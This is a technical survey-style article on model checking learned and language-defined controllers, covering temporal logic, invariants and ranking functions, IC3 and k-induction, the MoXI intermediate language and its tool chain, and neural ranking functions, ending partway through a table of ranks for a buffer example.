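# Neural model checking and intermediate languages for verifying learned and language-defined controllers

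## What it takes to model-check a controller

Model checking is an automatic technique for deciding whether every possible run of a system meets a stated requirement. It works on systems with finitely many states, or on systems that have a finite abstraction. Computer hardware was its first big success and software came later, as Clarke, Klieber and colleagues noted in *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (2012). A test tries some of the runs. A model checker accounts for all of them and returns a witness, which is either a run that violates the requirement or a proof that no such run exists. (There is also falsification, which only searches for violating runs. If it finds none, nothing follows.)

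A controller is the component that chooses what a system does next. Many controllers are now neural networks, and language models have begun to pick actions or write controllers. The basic ideas are easier to see in a much smaller example.

### A buffer and its controller

An example controller manages a buffer with room for ten items. At each step it either fills (adds one item) or drains (removes one). It repeats its last action, except that it drains when the level is exactly 7 and fills when the level is exactly 0. A four-bit counter stores the level, so it can run from 0 to 15, past the point where the buffer overflows, and it sticks at 15. The buffer starts empty, with "drain" as the last action.

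This is already a transition system, with variables (the level and the last action), allowed initial states and allowed steps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook version, which also attaches labels such as "empty" to states so that requirements can refer to them. The buffer has 16 × 2 = 32 states, and the controller visits only 14 of them. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows allowed steps. The controller is a policy, meaning a function from the current state to an action, and together with the buffer it forms the closed loop.

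A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For the buffer, the level must never exceed 10. If the controller violates this property, the finite run up to the overflow is enough to show it.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the buffer becomes empty infinitely often. No finite run can refute this, because the buffer might still empty later. A counterexample must be an infinite run, which in a finite system can be a loop that never passes through a state where the buffer is empty.

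Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses both kinds of requirement as statements about single runs. Its operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The safety requirement is G (level ≤ 10), and the liveness requirement is G F (level = 0), meaning "at every moment, the level will be 0 at some later point". Longer formulas combine requirements like these, as in Manganaris and colleagues' example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and reach the break room at least once.

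LTL cannot express how likely a behavior is. Suppose the valve sticks at random on one step in ten, leaving the level unchanged. Once the policy has fixed every choice of action, only chance remains, and the closed loop is a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express bounds on probabilities in such systems. For example, a PCTL requirement for the buffer is that, from level 7, the probability of reaching level 0 within ten steps is at least 0.98, written P≥0.98 [F≤10 (level = 0)]. This requirement holds because the buffer needs seven successful removals in ten tries, which has probability about 0.987. The sticky valve does violate the LTL liveness requirement, because on some runs it sticks forever. Together those runs have probability zero, but an LTL requirement must hold on every run, however unlikely.

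### Proofs, and why checking them is the easy part

The usual way to prove that the buffer with the reliable valve never overflows, without listing its states, is to find an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no step leads out of. If every state in the set is safe, every run is safe.

The requirement "level ≤ 10" fails the check because it includes the state with level 10 and "fill" as the last action. The level there is not 7, so the controller keeps filling and the buffer overflows. That state is unreachable, but "level ≤ 10" does not exclude it. The smaller set "level ≤ 7" works because the initial level is 0 and from 7 the controller can only go down. The check has two parts, which Bradley's *Understanding IC3* calls initiation (the set contains the initial states) and consecution (no step leaves the set). A state where consecution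 fails, like the one at level 10, is a counterexample to induction.

Liveness is proved differently, with a ranking function, which assigns each state a value that cannot keep decreasing forever. For the buffer, this value is the number of steps left until it is empty. The count is n when draining at level n and 14 − n when filling at level n, since the level has to rise to 7 and then fall to 0. Every step from a non-empty state lowers the count by one, and a whole number that starts at 13 or less must eventually reach 0, so the buffer always empties. This argument relies on the safety proof, because only the invariant rules out filling at level 9. From that state the controller would fill the buffer to 15 and stay there, so no such count exists.

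Finding "level ≤ 7" or "14 − n" took a small idea, but checking them only required looking at each possible step once. Much of the newer work depends on this difference. A checker can verify a proposed invariant without following long runs, by using a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a Boolean formula can be made true) to determine whether any state that satisfies the invariant has a successor that doesn't. An SMT solver does the same for formulas over numbers, bit-vectors or arrays. The check is the same whether a person, an algorithm or a neural network proposed the invariant.

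Since 2024, the hardware model checking competition has required tools competing at the bit level to supply proofs that a separate program can validate. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that validating all of the winning tool's answers, on the 248 problems it solved, added 34% to its total running time. Nearly all of the extra time went to checking proofs of safety, and only 2% to replaying runs that violated safety. *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) found that checking was also much faster than solving on models that use whole bit-vectors.

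Validation takes little time on average, but there are exceptions. In six cases in the 2024 competition, solving plus validation exceeded the one-hour solving limit by more than 5%. For five of those six problems, another tool had produced a proof that took under 100 seconds to validate, so the delay seems to have come more from an inefficient proof than from a hard problem. Validation also catches real mistakes. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the validators rejected 9 of 992 bit-level proofs and 23 of 833 violating runs.

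### How the classical algorithms search

The search is the hard part because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called state explosion. One buffer has 32 states, but ten independent buffers have 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and a factory is usually larger than that. The classical algorithms use different methods to avoid visiting those states one by one.

Binary decision diagrams are graphs that store a large set of states compactly. The checker starts from the set of initial states, adds all their successors, and repeats until no new states appear (for the buffer, 13 rounds reach all 14 states). Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) reported that checkers using these diagrams could usually handle hundreds of state variables, but that with more, the diagrams became too large for the computers of the time. The order of the variables also strongly affected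 the diagrams' size.

Bounded model checking checks runs of one length, k, at a time. It combines k copies of the transition relation into one formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which looks for a run of that length that violates the property. This works very well for finding bugs but poorly for proving their absence. Showing that no run of 20 steps overflows the buffer doesn't rule out an overflow at step 21.

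The k-induction method closes that gap by strengthening the induction step. It assumes the requirement for k consecutive states and tries to derive it for the next one, while bounded checking covers the start. On the buffer, k = 3 still fails, because the levels 8, 9 and 10 all satisfy "level ≤ 10" and 11 follows. The proof succeeds with k = 4 because no filling step leads to level 8. In the standard version of the method, a large enough k always exists for a finite system when the property holds, but Bradley warns that it can be prohibitively large.

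Bradley's IC3 avoids the long formulas. It keeps a sequence of sets, called frames, where frame i contains at least every state reachable within i steps, and it shrinks these sets by adding lemmas, which are small facts about the system. On the buffer, the solver finds the state that can overflow in one step, where the level is 10 and the last action is "fill". In binary, 10 is 1010, so five facts describe this state, one for each bit and one for the last action. IC3 tries to drop some of these facts so that the lemma excludes as many states as possible, not just this one, while still passing initiation and consecution relative to the frame. Here it can drop four of the five, which leaves the lemma "the top bit is never 1". This lemma is equivalent to "level ≤ 7" and completes the proof.

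In real designs, often no lemma can exclude the troublesome state yet, so IC3 works backward through the state's predecessors and learns lemmas about them first. After each round, it pushes lemmas forward to later frames. If two neighbouring frames become equal, they form an inductive invariant. If the backward search reaches an initial state instead, IC3 has found a violating run.

None of this has eliminated state explosion. Preiner and colleagues counted 86 of 594 bit-level problems in the 2025 competition that no entrant solved within an hour per problem on a 16-core machine.

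### Four places for a network or a language model

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to act as a ranking function for a hardware design. The network serves as the proof of correctness once a solver has checked it over all states. If training produces a bad ranking function, the check fails and the tool has no proof yet, but it does not wrongly report that the design is correct.

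A network or language model can also guide the search for a proof while a conventional algorithm checks the proof, so bad guidance wastes time but doesn't make the verdict unsound. *A-IC3* (2026) applies learning to the step in which IC3 drops facts from a lemma. *Agentic-IC3* (2026) uses the meaning of the design to guide the proof search, but a lemma must still pass initiation and relative consecution before it enters a frame.

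The controller under test may itself be a neural network, or a language model that picks the actions, in which case the checker is used to find that model's errors. This is difficult because the policy is now part of the transition system, and a policy with thousands or billions of weights is much harder to reason about than a policy with two exceptions and a default.

Last, a language model may write the weights of a policy or translate a written description of a controller into a formal model. An error in writing the weights doesn't invalidate the proof, since the checker examines the weights as they are. An error in the translation is worse, because the proof then applies to a controller that nobody will run. For example, if the description is "drain at 7" but the formal model drains at 6, the checker can correctly prove the model safe, and no solver query on the model alone will reveal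 the mismatch.

### The network alone and the closed loop

Much neural network verification is open-loop, meaning that it considers the network in isolation and checks whether all outputs for a given range of inputs satisfy some condition. A typical example is checking whether an image classifier keeps its answer when the image is slightly noisy. Closed-loop verification checks the network and its environment together over successive steps.

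Open-loop and closed-loop checks can disagree in both directions. A network that drains the buffer at every level of 7 or more and fills it at every level below 7 passes two sensible open-loop checks, "drain when the level is high" and "fill when empty". In the loop, however, the level climbs to 7 and then alternates between 6 and 7, so the buffer never empties. The original controller fails the check "drain when the level is high", because at level 9 it keeps filling if its last action was "fill". It is still safe in the loop, because the level never reaches 9.

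ACAS Xu is a real collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its developers proposed replacing a very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks, which became a popular benchmark. Most work on these networks checked open-loop properties, such as whether an intruder straight ahead and approaching always leads to a turn. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the more important property that the aircraft do not collide. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the networks receive to a grid, then worked backward from near mid-air collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, at the same altitude) to look for a path from a legitimate starting position. They usually found one in under a minute. The encounters still ended in near-collisions when they replayed them on the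 original networks without rounding.

In one of these failures, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system orders a turn that steers it back in. The failures occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight. Simulation would probably have missed some of them. When the two aircraft began at different altitudes, each batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 0.07 collisions. The method could also prove safety under narrower conditions. With the aircraft's own speed held between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran verified the rounded system in about 32 minutes, but that proof does not carry over to the original networks.

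Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long horizon, because small errors add up and the policy's actions determine which states it meets next. They also find that single-step tools are the most mature, while closed-loop verification still lacks standard benchmarks. Size is a large part of the reason for this gap. Open-loop verifiers can handle large networks by bounding their outputs in parallel on graphics processors, but for closed loops with nonlinear dynamics, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle in *Closing the Loop*.

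Any controller must be given to a model checker in a format it can read. People write models in languages such as SMV, while checking engines read simpler formats such as AIGER and BTOR2. The intermediate language MoXI is meant to be a common format between the two, so that each modeling language needs one translator instead of one for each engine, and different engines can attempt the same problem.

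## A common language between models and checkers

Some of the designers of MoXI (Model eXchange Interlingua) had run into the format problem while checking designs for NASA's Automated Airspace Concept, a plan for automated air traffic control. Rozier, Dureja and colleagues describe this in *MoXI*, the 2024 paper that defines the language. Engineers had cut 20,250 possible configurations to 1,620, and the team had 34 formulas to check on them. The team designed a faster algorithm, FuseIC3, but had no easy way to compare it with the best existing ones. Their checker, nuXmv, was closed source, so they could neither add an algorithm to it nor see how closely it followed the published ones. No other tool combined the algorithms they needed with support for SMV, the project's modeling language. They rewrote two existing algorithms from scratch to show that theirs was 5.48 times faster. The extra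 work limited how much model checking the NASA project did.

Other SMV users have the same problem. *The MoXI Model Exchange Tool Suite* (Johannsen, Nukala and colleagues, also 2024) lists industrial systems modeled in SMV, including a Boeing wheel brake. But CadenceSMV is available only as an old 32-bit program, NuSMV is no longer actively maintained, and its successor, nuXmv, is closed-source. The strong open-source engines, such as AVR, Pono, BtorMC and ABC, read the circuit formats AIGER or Btor2. It is hard to convince a brake designer that a long list of logic gates is a faithful model of the brake. When one of these engines finds a violation, it reports it in terms of the circuit, so someone has to work out what it means in the original model.

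Connecting five modeling languages directly to eight engines would take 40 translators, one for each pair, and 40 more to translate witnesses back. With a common language, 13 in each direction are enough, one for each modeling language and each engine.

### Defining a system

MoXI extends SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, and inherits its bit-vectors, arrays, integers and reals. Its designers expect tools to write and read it, so the syntax is easy to parse and has few conveniences for people. In *MoXIchecker*, Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2024) use a three-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step. The question is whether it can ever be odd. With shorter names and the optional parts left out, the whole model is:

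```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(define-system Counter
  :output ((n (_ BitVec 3)))
  :init   (= n #b000)
  :trans  (= n' (bvadd n #b010)))

(check-system Counter
  :output    ((n (_ BitVec 3)))
  :reachable (odd (= (bvurem n #b010) #b001))
  :query     (q (odd)))
```

The first line selects the theory of bit-vectors, `bvadd` is addition, and `bvurem` is the remainder after division. The `define-system` command describes a transition system and can have these parts:

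- `:input`, `:output` and `:local` declare the variables and their types. The environment chooses the inputs.
- `:init` is a condition on the first state.
- `:trans` is a condition on each step. A prime marks the value after the step, so `n'` is the next value of `n`.
- `:inv` is a condition on every state.
- `:subsys` includes a copy of another system and connects its inputs and outputs to variables of the enclosing one.

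An `:inv` condition is part of the system's definition, so states that break it don't belong to the system. It is easy to confuse with the inductive invariants of the previous section, which were things to prove. If someone wrote "level ≤ 10" as the `:inv` of the buffer, overflow would be impossible by definition, and a checker's correct report that the buffer never overflows would be useless.

The first state of a run satisfies the `:init` formula I, every state satisfies the `:inv` formula P, and every state together with its successor satisfies the `:trans` formula T. Rozier and colleagues write this as I ∧ always (P ∧ T), where ∧ means "and". Each subsystem adds its own conditions to this formula, with its variables renamed to match the connections. Every subsystem's P and T apply at every step, so the subsystems all move together, which is called synchronous composition.

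Johannsen and colleagues use subsystems to build a three-bit counter out of three one-bit counters, each with a latch (a circuit that stores one bit). They put it beside a counter that stores a single three-bit number, give both the same input, and check whether the outputs can ever differ. The outputs can't differ, so the two designs are equivalent. A closed loop can also be built from subsystems. The controller is one, the buffer is another, and the enclosing system connects the controller's action to the buffer and the buffer's level to the controller.

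Because T can be any formula, a modeler can accidentally write one that leaves some state without a successor. MoXI treats this as an error because its systems run forever, and one that is meant to stop should repeat its final state. The error can hide a violation. For example, if a model of the buffer has no rule for what happens once the level is 11, no run contains that state, because MoXI requires every state of a run to have a successor. A search for "level > 10" then finds nothing.

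Two conditions rule out dead ends. Every first input must be compatible with some initial state, and from every reachable state, every next input must lead to some next state. Checking the second condition exactly requires knowing which states are reachable, which is what the model checker is used to determine. Rozier and colleagues also give a simpler version that covers all states, including unreachable ones. It is enough to exclude dead ends, but some models with no reachable dead ends fail it.

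### Querying a system

The `check-system` command takes a defined system and one or more queries. For each query, the checker looks for a run that meets every condition on a list. A `:reachable` condition R must hold at some point in the run. An `:assumption` A must hold throughout and restricts the inputs. A `:fairness` condition F must hold infinitely often. (There is also `:current`, which replaces the usual initial condition, so that a search can start somewhere else.) With two reachability conditions, the full formula is:

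I ∧ always (P ∧ T) ∧ always A ∧ eventually R₁ ∧ eventually R₂ ∧ always eventually F

A finite run is enough to satisfy a query without a fairness condition, but a query with one requires an infinite run. The same run must reach both targets, R₁ and R₂, though they can hold at different moments.

The answer is "sat" if such a run exists, "unsat" if none does, and "unknown" if, for example, the checker ran out of time. To check a safety property, the user makes the bad states the target, so "sat" means the property is violated and "unsat" means it holds.

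The requirement that the buffer empties infinitely often failed in the previous section because the valve could stick forever. In MoXI, a modeler can rule this out by making the valve's state an input and adding the fairness condition that the valve works infinitely often. The requirement then holds. To express the requirement, the modeler adds a small observer system that can switch on at any step. The checker looks for a counterexample, which is a fair run on which the observer switches on and the buffer is never empty again. Standard constructions produce such observers for any LTL formula.

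MoXI doesn't support probabilities, so it can't express the buffer's 0.98 bound. JANI, a format that comes up later with probabilistic models of neural policies, does support them.

For a "sat" answer, the checker returns a run consisting of a prefix and a loop that repeats forever. The loop is empty if a finite run is enough. An "unsat" answer can include a proof, but the 2024 definition only requires SMT-LIB syntax and leaves the proof's content open.

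### Proving that the counter is never odd

The counter's values are 0, 2, 4, 6, 0, and so on, since three bits cannot hold 8. With k-induction, k = 1 is enough to prove that it is never odd. The base case is that the initial value, 0, is even. The step case is that if n is even and n′ = n + 2, then n′ is even. A solver confirms both by failing to find a solution to either of these formulas:

- base: n = 0 and n mod 2 = 1
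- step: n mod 2 = 0 and n′ = n + 2 and n′ mod 2 = 1

The step case includes the jump from 6 back to 0, so it depends on the data type. If the counter wrapped around at 7 instead of 8, it would go from 6 to 1, and the step case would fail.

Ates and colleagues, who call the variable s, print the step as s′ = s + 1 in one place. This is a slip, because their model adds 2. With + 1 the proof would fail immediately, since 0 is even and 1 is odd.

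### How MoXI compares with AIGER, Btor2, VMT and SMV

AIGER describes a circuit bit by bit. In AIGER the counter would be three latches. Adding 2 leaves the lowest bit unchanged, flips the middle bit, and flips the top bit if the middle bit was 1. This makes the proof even easier to see, because a number is odd when its lowest bit is 1, and that bit starts at 0 and never changes. For most arithmetic, though, splitting numbers into bits hides structure that a solver could use. Btor2 keeps whole words together, so "n + 2" is a single line. According to Froleyks and colleagues, the hardware competition's word-level track, which is based on Btor2, began in 2019.

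VMT (verification modulo theories) is closer to MoXI, since it also describes initial states and steps with SMT-LIB formulas, but it only allows flat systems. SMV is the only format in the table that people commonly write by hand.

| Format | Data types | Hierarchy | Time | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGER | Single bits | None | Discrete steps; a circuit computes each next value | Safety; also liveness since version 1.9 (2011) |
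| Btor2 | Fixed-width bit-vectors and arrays | None | Discrete steps; a function computes each next value | Safety and liveness |
| VMT | SMT-LIB types, including integers and reals | None | Discrete steps; any formula can relate two states | Safety and liveness |
| SMV | Booleans, named values, words and arrays; nuXmv adds integers and reals | Modules | Discrete steps; assignments or formulas | Invariants and LTL, among others |
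| MoXI | SMT-LIB types, including integers and reals | Subsystems | Discrete steps; any formula can relate two states | Reachability, with or without fairness; LTL through observers |

A format can include a feature long before any checker supports it. Btor2 has had a keyword for liveness, `justice`, since it was defined in 2018. The keyword is followed by a list of conditions, and the system violates the property if some run meets every condition infinitely often. Perez-Lopez, Chien and colleagues (2026) write in *Pono 2.0* that their checker is, to their knowledge, the first to verify liveness properties of Btor2 systems.

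One of Pono's two methods for checking liveness turns the problem into a safety problem. It adds a second copy of every state variable and an extra input that can save the current state into the copy at any moment. If the system later returns to the saved state, it has completed a loop, and a loop that meets the conditions is a violation. Any safety engine can check whether such a loop is possible, but it has to handle twice as many state variables.

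### From SMV to Btor2 and back

Johannsen and colleagues follow one small model, an eight-bit delay circuit, through the whole chain. Its output `o` starts at 0 and then repeats the input `i` one step late. The requirement that `o` never equals 2 is false, because `i` can be 2.

In the SMV version, the module `Delay` contains the rule, and the main module contains an instance of `Delay` called `D`. The translator smv2moxi preserves this hierarchy by turning each module into one `define-system` command. It creates the variables `D.i` and `D.o` for the instance and adds an `:inv` condition that keeps them equal to `i` and `o`. It also negates the requirement, so "o = 2" becomes the target of a `:reachable` condition. For requirements in LTL, it first runs a separate program, PANDA, to turn the formula into an observer.

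A second translator, moxi2btor, then writes one Btor2 file per query. It has to bridge three differences between the languages.

Btor2 has no subsystems, so the translator flattens the model by merging the contents of `Delay` into the main system. Names like `D.o` still show where each variable came from.

The languages also describe steps differently. In Btor2, a variable has at most one initial value and one function that computes its next value. MoXI allows any formula, such as "the next value is larger than the current one", which no single function captures. To handle this, the translator generally makes three copies of each variable, called `.init`, `.cur` and `.next`. The `.init` and `.next` copies have no assignment, so they can take any value. The file sets `.cur` to `.init` at the start and to `.next` after every step. Constraints then rule out the wrong values by requiring `D.o.init`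 to be 0 and `D.o.next` to equal `D.i.cur`. In this model, only `D.o` needs all three copies.

The translation is clumsy. It uses six eight-bit variables and a flag for the delay circuit, which a person could write in Btor2 with one eight-bit input and one eight-bit state variable. Rozier and colleagues describe their translations as proofs of concept that aim to be correct and transparent, not efficient.

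The flag is needed because of the third difference, which concerns queries with several targets. Suppose a user wants a run of the buffer that visits both level 3 and level 7. A MoXI query with two targets means this, but a Btor2 file with two `bad` conditions requests a run that reaches at least one of them. Requiring both levels in a single condition doesn't help, because the level is never 3 and 7 at once. The translator therefore gives each target a one-bit flag, which starts at 0, changes to 1 after the target has held, and stays at 1. The bad states are those in which every flag is 1.

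On the delay circuit, a Btor2 checker returns a violating run with three states:

| State | `i.cur` | `o.cur` | `D.o.next` | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (any) | 0 | (any) | 1 |

The violation happens in state 1. State 2 is there only because the flag changes one step late. To translate the run back to MoXI, the program btorwit2moxiwit drops the last state, keeps the `.cur` copies and restores their MoXI names. It relies on comments that moxi2btor left in the Btor2 file, which also record details such as which bit pattern stands for which named value. Finally, moxiwit2smvwit translates the run into SMV notation. The user sees two states, the first with input 2 and output 0 and the second with output 2.

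A user can check a violation by replaying it on the original SMV model, but a "safe" verdict can be trusted only if the translation is correct. Johannsen and colleagues inspected handwritten examples, checked the types in the translated files, and compared the verdicts with nuXmv's, which agreed on every query. They also found that some example files distributed with nuXmv broke the grammar in its manual. Nobody had formally proved the translators correct, although both MoXI papers suggest doing so with a theorem prover. Tools covered in a later section can certify results for Btor2, but their certificates can't be translated back to MoXI until MoXI has a format for them.

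### How much the translation costs

Johannsen and colleagues tested the chain on 960 SMV models, with a limit of one hour and 8 GB of memory for each checker. The setup with MoXI solved 57% more unsafe cases than nuXmv alone using bounded model checking, and 6% more safe cases using k-induction.

These numbers compare nuXmv alone with the best result for each model from a portfolio of several checkers. The portfolio includes nuXmv, so it can't do worse. To get the same benefit, a user would have to run up to four checkers side by side on every model. The gain comes from the checkers' use of different SMT solvers with different strengths. In a separate test of IC3-based algorithms on the same kind of models, Rozier and colleagues found that nuXmv, AVR and Pono performed similarly on their own and noticeably better as a group. Their verdicts never conflicted.

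Translation through MoXI added little time. AVR and Pono performed about as well as nuXmv, which read the SMV files directly, even though their times included translation. The choice of models may have helped, because many were originally Btor2 files that had been translated into SMV, so the chain was partly reversing an earlier translation. Models written in SMV from the start could be harder for it to handle.

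### A checker that reads MoXI directly

Translating a model to Btor2 limits it to what Btor2 can express, which excludes integers and real numbers. MoXIchecker, by Ates and colleagues, was the first checker to work on MoXI without translating it to another modeling language. Its roughly 700 lines of Python build the formulas for the initial states, the steps and the target, and pass them to an existing SMT solver. It offers bounded model checking, k-induction and IC3.

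In their July 2024 preprint, Ates and colleagues reported that MoXIchecker solved 178 of 382 bit-vector tasks. AVR, the best of the tools run on Btor2 translations of the tasks, solved 175. Every tool ran k-induction, with 15 minutes of processor time per task. The published version used 453 tasks, 41 of them with arrays. MoXIchecker solved 222 of these, and the best tool run on translations solved 221. In both versions, MoXIchecker solved 17 tasks that the translator could not convert to Btor2.

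Those 17 tasks account for MoXIchecker's entire lead. In the published test, both MoXIchecker and the AVR route solved 205 tasks, MoXIchecker alone solved 17, and AVR alone solved 16, so AVR was ahead on the models that could be translated. MoXIchecker's result is still good for a small Python program compared with highly optimized C++ checkers. On the slower tasks, it spent over 90% of its running time in the SMT solver, so the use of Python hardly mattered. MoXIchecker was also faster on 156 of the 205 shared tasks, partly because the translated route takes roughly three seconds to start.

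The choice of solver made more difference than the choice of route. MoXIchecker solved 27 of the 41 array tasks with MathSAT but only 17 with Z3. On the tasks without arrays, it did slightly better with Z3, solving 200 compared with 195 with MathSAT.

To test integers and reals, Ates and colleagues made nine small tasks by hand because they found no public ones. MoXIchecker solved all nine. The translated route did not support the five tasks with real numbers. In the four with integers, it replaced each integer with a 32-bit number, which led to one timeout and three wrong answers. Two of the wrong answers were false alarms, and the third reported an unsafe system as safe.

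Both kinds of error are easy to construct. A number that starts at 1 and doubles at every step is never 0, but a 32-bit version is 0 after 32 doublings, which would cause a false alarm. An integer that grows by 1 at every step eventually passes 5 billion, but a 32-bit number never does, so a checker could wrongly conclude that the system never reaches that value. Nine handmade tasks are too few to measure performance on integer problems, but the one false "safe" shows that a translation can make a verdict wrong even if the checker works perfectly.

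The version of MoXIchecker in the published test did not support subsystems, fairness conditions or quantifiers, and it returned a verdict without a witness. In a talk in May, Ates, Beyer and colleagues (2025) reported preliminary support for subsystems. They also reported that the JSON version of MoXI, which their tool reads, nests brackets so deeply that Python's standard parser can't load many of the tasks.

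### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The MoXI project's page lists several checkers that use the language natively, including MoXIchecker, a version of Kind 2 from the University of Iowa, an LTL tool called Black, and Pono. It lists another, Sally, as "coming soon". The entry for Pono seems premature, because Perez-Lopez and colleagues still called its MoXI support "forthcoming" in 2026, a year after the May 2025 talk announced that work on it was under way.

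In 2024 Johannsen and colleagues were also writing a link to MoXI from Yosys, an open-source tool that processes Verilog hardware designs. The link would supply realistic designs as benchmarks, which MoXI needs because many of its existing benchmarks are reused Btor2 files. The project's page does not mention a finished version.

Software verifiers could also serve as engines for MoXI. Btor2C translates Btor2 files into C, which any verifier for C programs could then check. Johannsen and colleagues write that MoXI could gain at least 59 verifiers this way. The talk *Extending the MoXI Eco System* (July 2024) gave the number as 26 and added that nobody had evaluated the route yet.

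Competitions have done a lot to make AIGER and Btor2 standard, but MoXI doesn't have one. The same talk listed an annual MoXI competition as "just proposed", and a tool competition was still on the wish list in May 2025. All four tracks of that year's hardware model checking competition, HWMCC (2025), used Btor2 or AIGER.

Asynchronous composition is also missing. It lets one subsystem take a step while the others wait, which suits systems such as two robots that run on separate clocks. *A Model Checking Intermediate Language*, the original proposal from January 2023, included it. The 2024 definition of MoXI mentions it in the main text, but a footnote postpones it to a later version. Modelers can imitate it by adding an input that selects which subsystem moves and a rule that the others keep their values.

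In *SV-LIB 1.0*, Beyer, who also co-developed MoXIchecker, Ernst and colleagues (2025) propose a separate common language for software, also based on SMT-LIB. They argue that MoXI and VMT describe transition systems without control flow (loops, procedures and the order of statements) and have limited support for witnesses. In SV-LIB, the program, its specification and the witness all use the same language. A loop invariant or ranking function that one tool finds can go straight into a file for another tool to check, which MoXI left open in 2024.

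Btor2 also remains attractive as a common language. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) uses it as the shared format for programs in five processor instruction sets. Two of these, RISC-V and AArch64, each have two independently built translations into Btor2, so a mistake in one translation can show up as a disagreement with the other. Every Btor2 problem can also be translated into SMT-LIB, which gives a second way to check the solver's answer. Comparing independent translations doesn't prove either of them correct, but it takes much less work than a formal proof.

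### Neural controllers

None of these projects puts a neural controller into MoXI or Btor2. Their models are mostly circuits, small arithmetic systems and translated programs.

Neither MoXI nor Btor2 rules out encoding a neural network. A common type of artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0. MoXI can express this exactly with an if-then-else over real numbers. Btor2 would require rounding the weights and signals to fixed-width numbers first, and the proof would apply to the rounded network.

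Size is probably the bigger obstacle. The counter needed one addition per step. A small policy with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and one output needs 64 + 1,024 + 32 = 1,120 multiplications and 64 if-then-else choices per decision. A bounded check of 20 decisions puts 20 copies of the network into one formula, with 22,400 multiplications and 1,280 choices.

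## Neural networks as proofs that something eventually happens

The formula at the end of the last section was large because it held 20 copies of a policy with 64 hidden neurons. The method that Giacobbe and colleagues published in 2024 also puts a neural network into a solver's formula, but the network has only 13 hidden neurons and the formula covers a single step. This network is a ranking function for an ordinary hardware design, not a controller.

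The method takes a design in SystemVerilog, a language for describing chips, and a requirement in LTL. It trains the network on random runs of the design and then uses a solver to check the network on every possible step.

### From a requirement to an automaton

Giacobbe and colleagues explain the method on a small buffer controller that behaves almost exactly like the one in the first section. It fills to level 7, drains to level 0 and starts again. The difference is that its counter has three bits, so the level cannot exceed 7, and 7 counts as full. A mode bit m becomes 1 just after the buffer is empty and 0 just after it is full. The requirement is that the buffer is full infinitely often and empty infinitely often:

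Φ = G F full ∧ G F empty

A ranking function shows that something happens only finitely often, so the method works with the negation of the requirement:

¬Φ = F G ¬full ∨ F G ¬empty

The method has to prove that no run reaches a point after which the buffer is never full again or never empty again.

Spot, an existing translation tool, turns ¬Φ into a Büchi automaton, which reads an infinite sequence and accepts or rejects it. The automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and a set of fair states (most textbooks call them accepting states), and transitions with conditions. At each step it reads the design's current signals, such as "full", and may follow any transition whose condition they satisfy. If there is none, it is stuck. It accepts the sequence if some choice of transitions visits fair states infinitely often.

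The automaton for the buffer has three states:

- q0 is the start state. It can stay where it is at any step, move to q1 if the buffer is not full, or move to q2 if the buffer is not empty.
- q1 is fair. It can only stay where it is, and only while the buffer is not full.
- q2 is fair. It can only stay where it is, and only while the buffer is not empty.

To accept a run on which the buffer stops being full, the automaton has to wait in q0 until the last full state has passed and then move to q1. It needs a choice of when to move because the states read so far don't determine whether another full state will follow. No Büchi automaton without such choices can accept exactly the sequences in which "full" occurs finitely often.

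The method then runs the design and the automaton side by side on one clock. This combined system is called the product, and each of its states is a pair (s, q) of a design state and an automaton state. The buffer has 16 states (eight levels and two modes), so the product has 16 × 3 = 48. A run of the design violates Φ exactly when the product has a matching run that visits fair states infinitely often. The observers that MoXI models use for LTL formulas work the same way.

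This reduction is much older than the neural method. Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* treats both programs and specifications as languages, meaning sets of infinite sequences. The design meets the requirement if its language shares no sequence with the language of ¬Φ. A conventional checker searches the product for a reachable loop through a fair state, while the neural method tries to prove that no such loop exists.

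### Two conditions and a short proof

The ranking function V gives every pair (s, q) a number. It reads the design's registers and the automaton state, but not the inputs. For every step of the product from (s, q) to (s′, q′), two conditions must hold:

1. V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′), so the rank never rises.
2. If q is fair, V(s, q) > V(s′, q′), so the rank falls whenever the product leaves a fair state.

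Suppose both conditions hold, the ranks are whole numbers, and some run of the design violates Φ. Then the product has a matching run that visits fair states infinitely often. By condition 2, the rank drops by at least 1 after each of those visits, and by condition 1, it never rises in between. The rank would therefore fall without limit. But hardware has finitely many states, so V has a smallest value, and this contradiction shows that no run violates Φ.

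### Ranks for the buffer

This table shows one full cycle of the buffer, starting just after it was full:

| Level | m | Rank in q0 | Rank in q1 | Rank in q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 (empty) | 0 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
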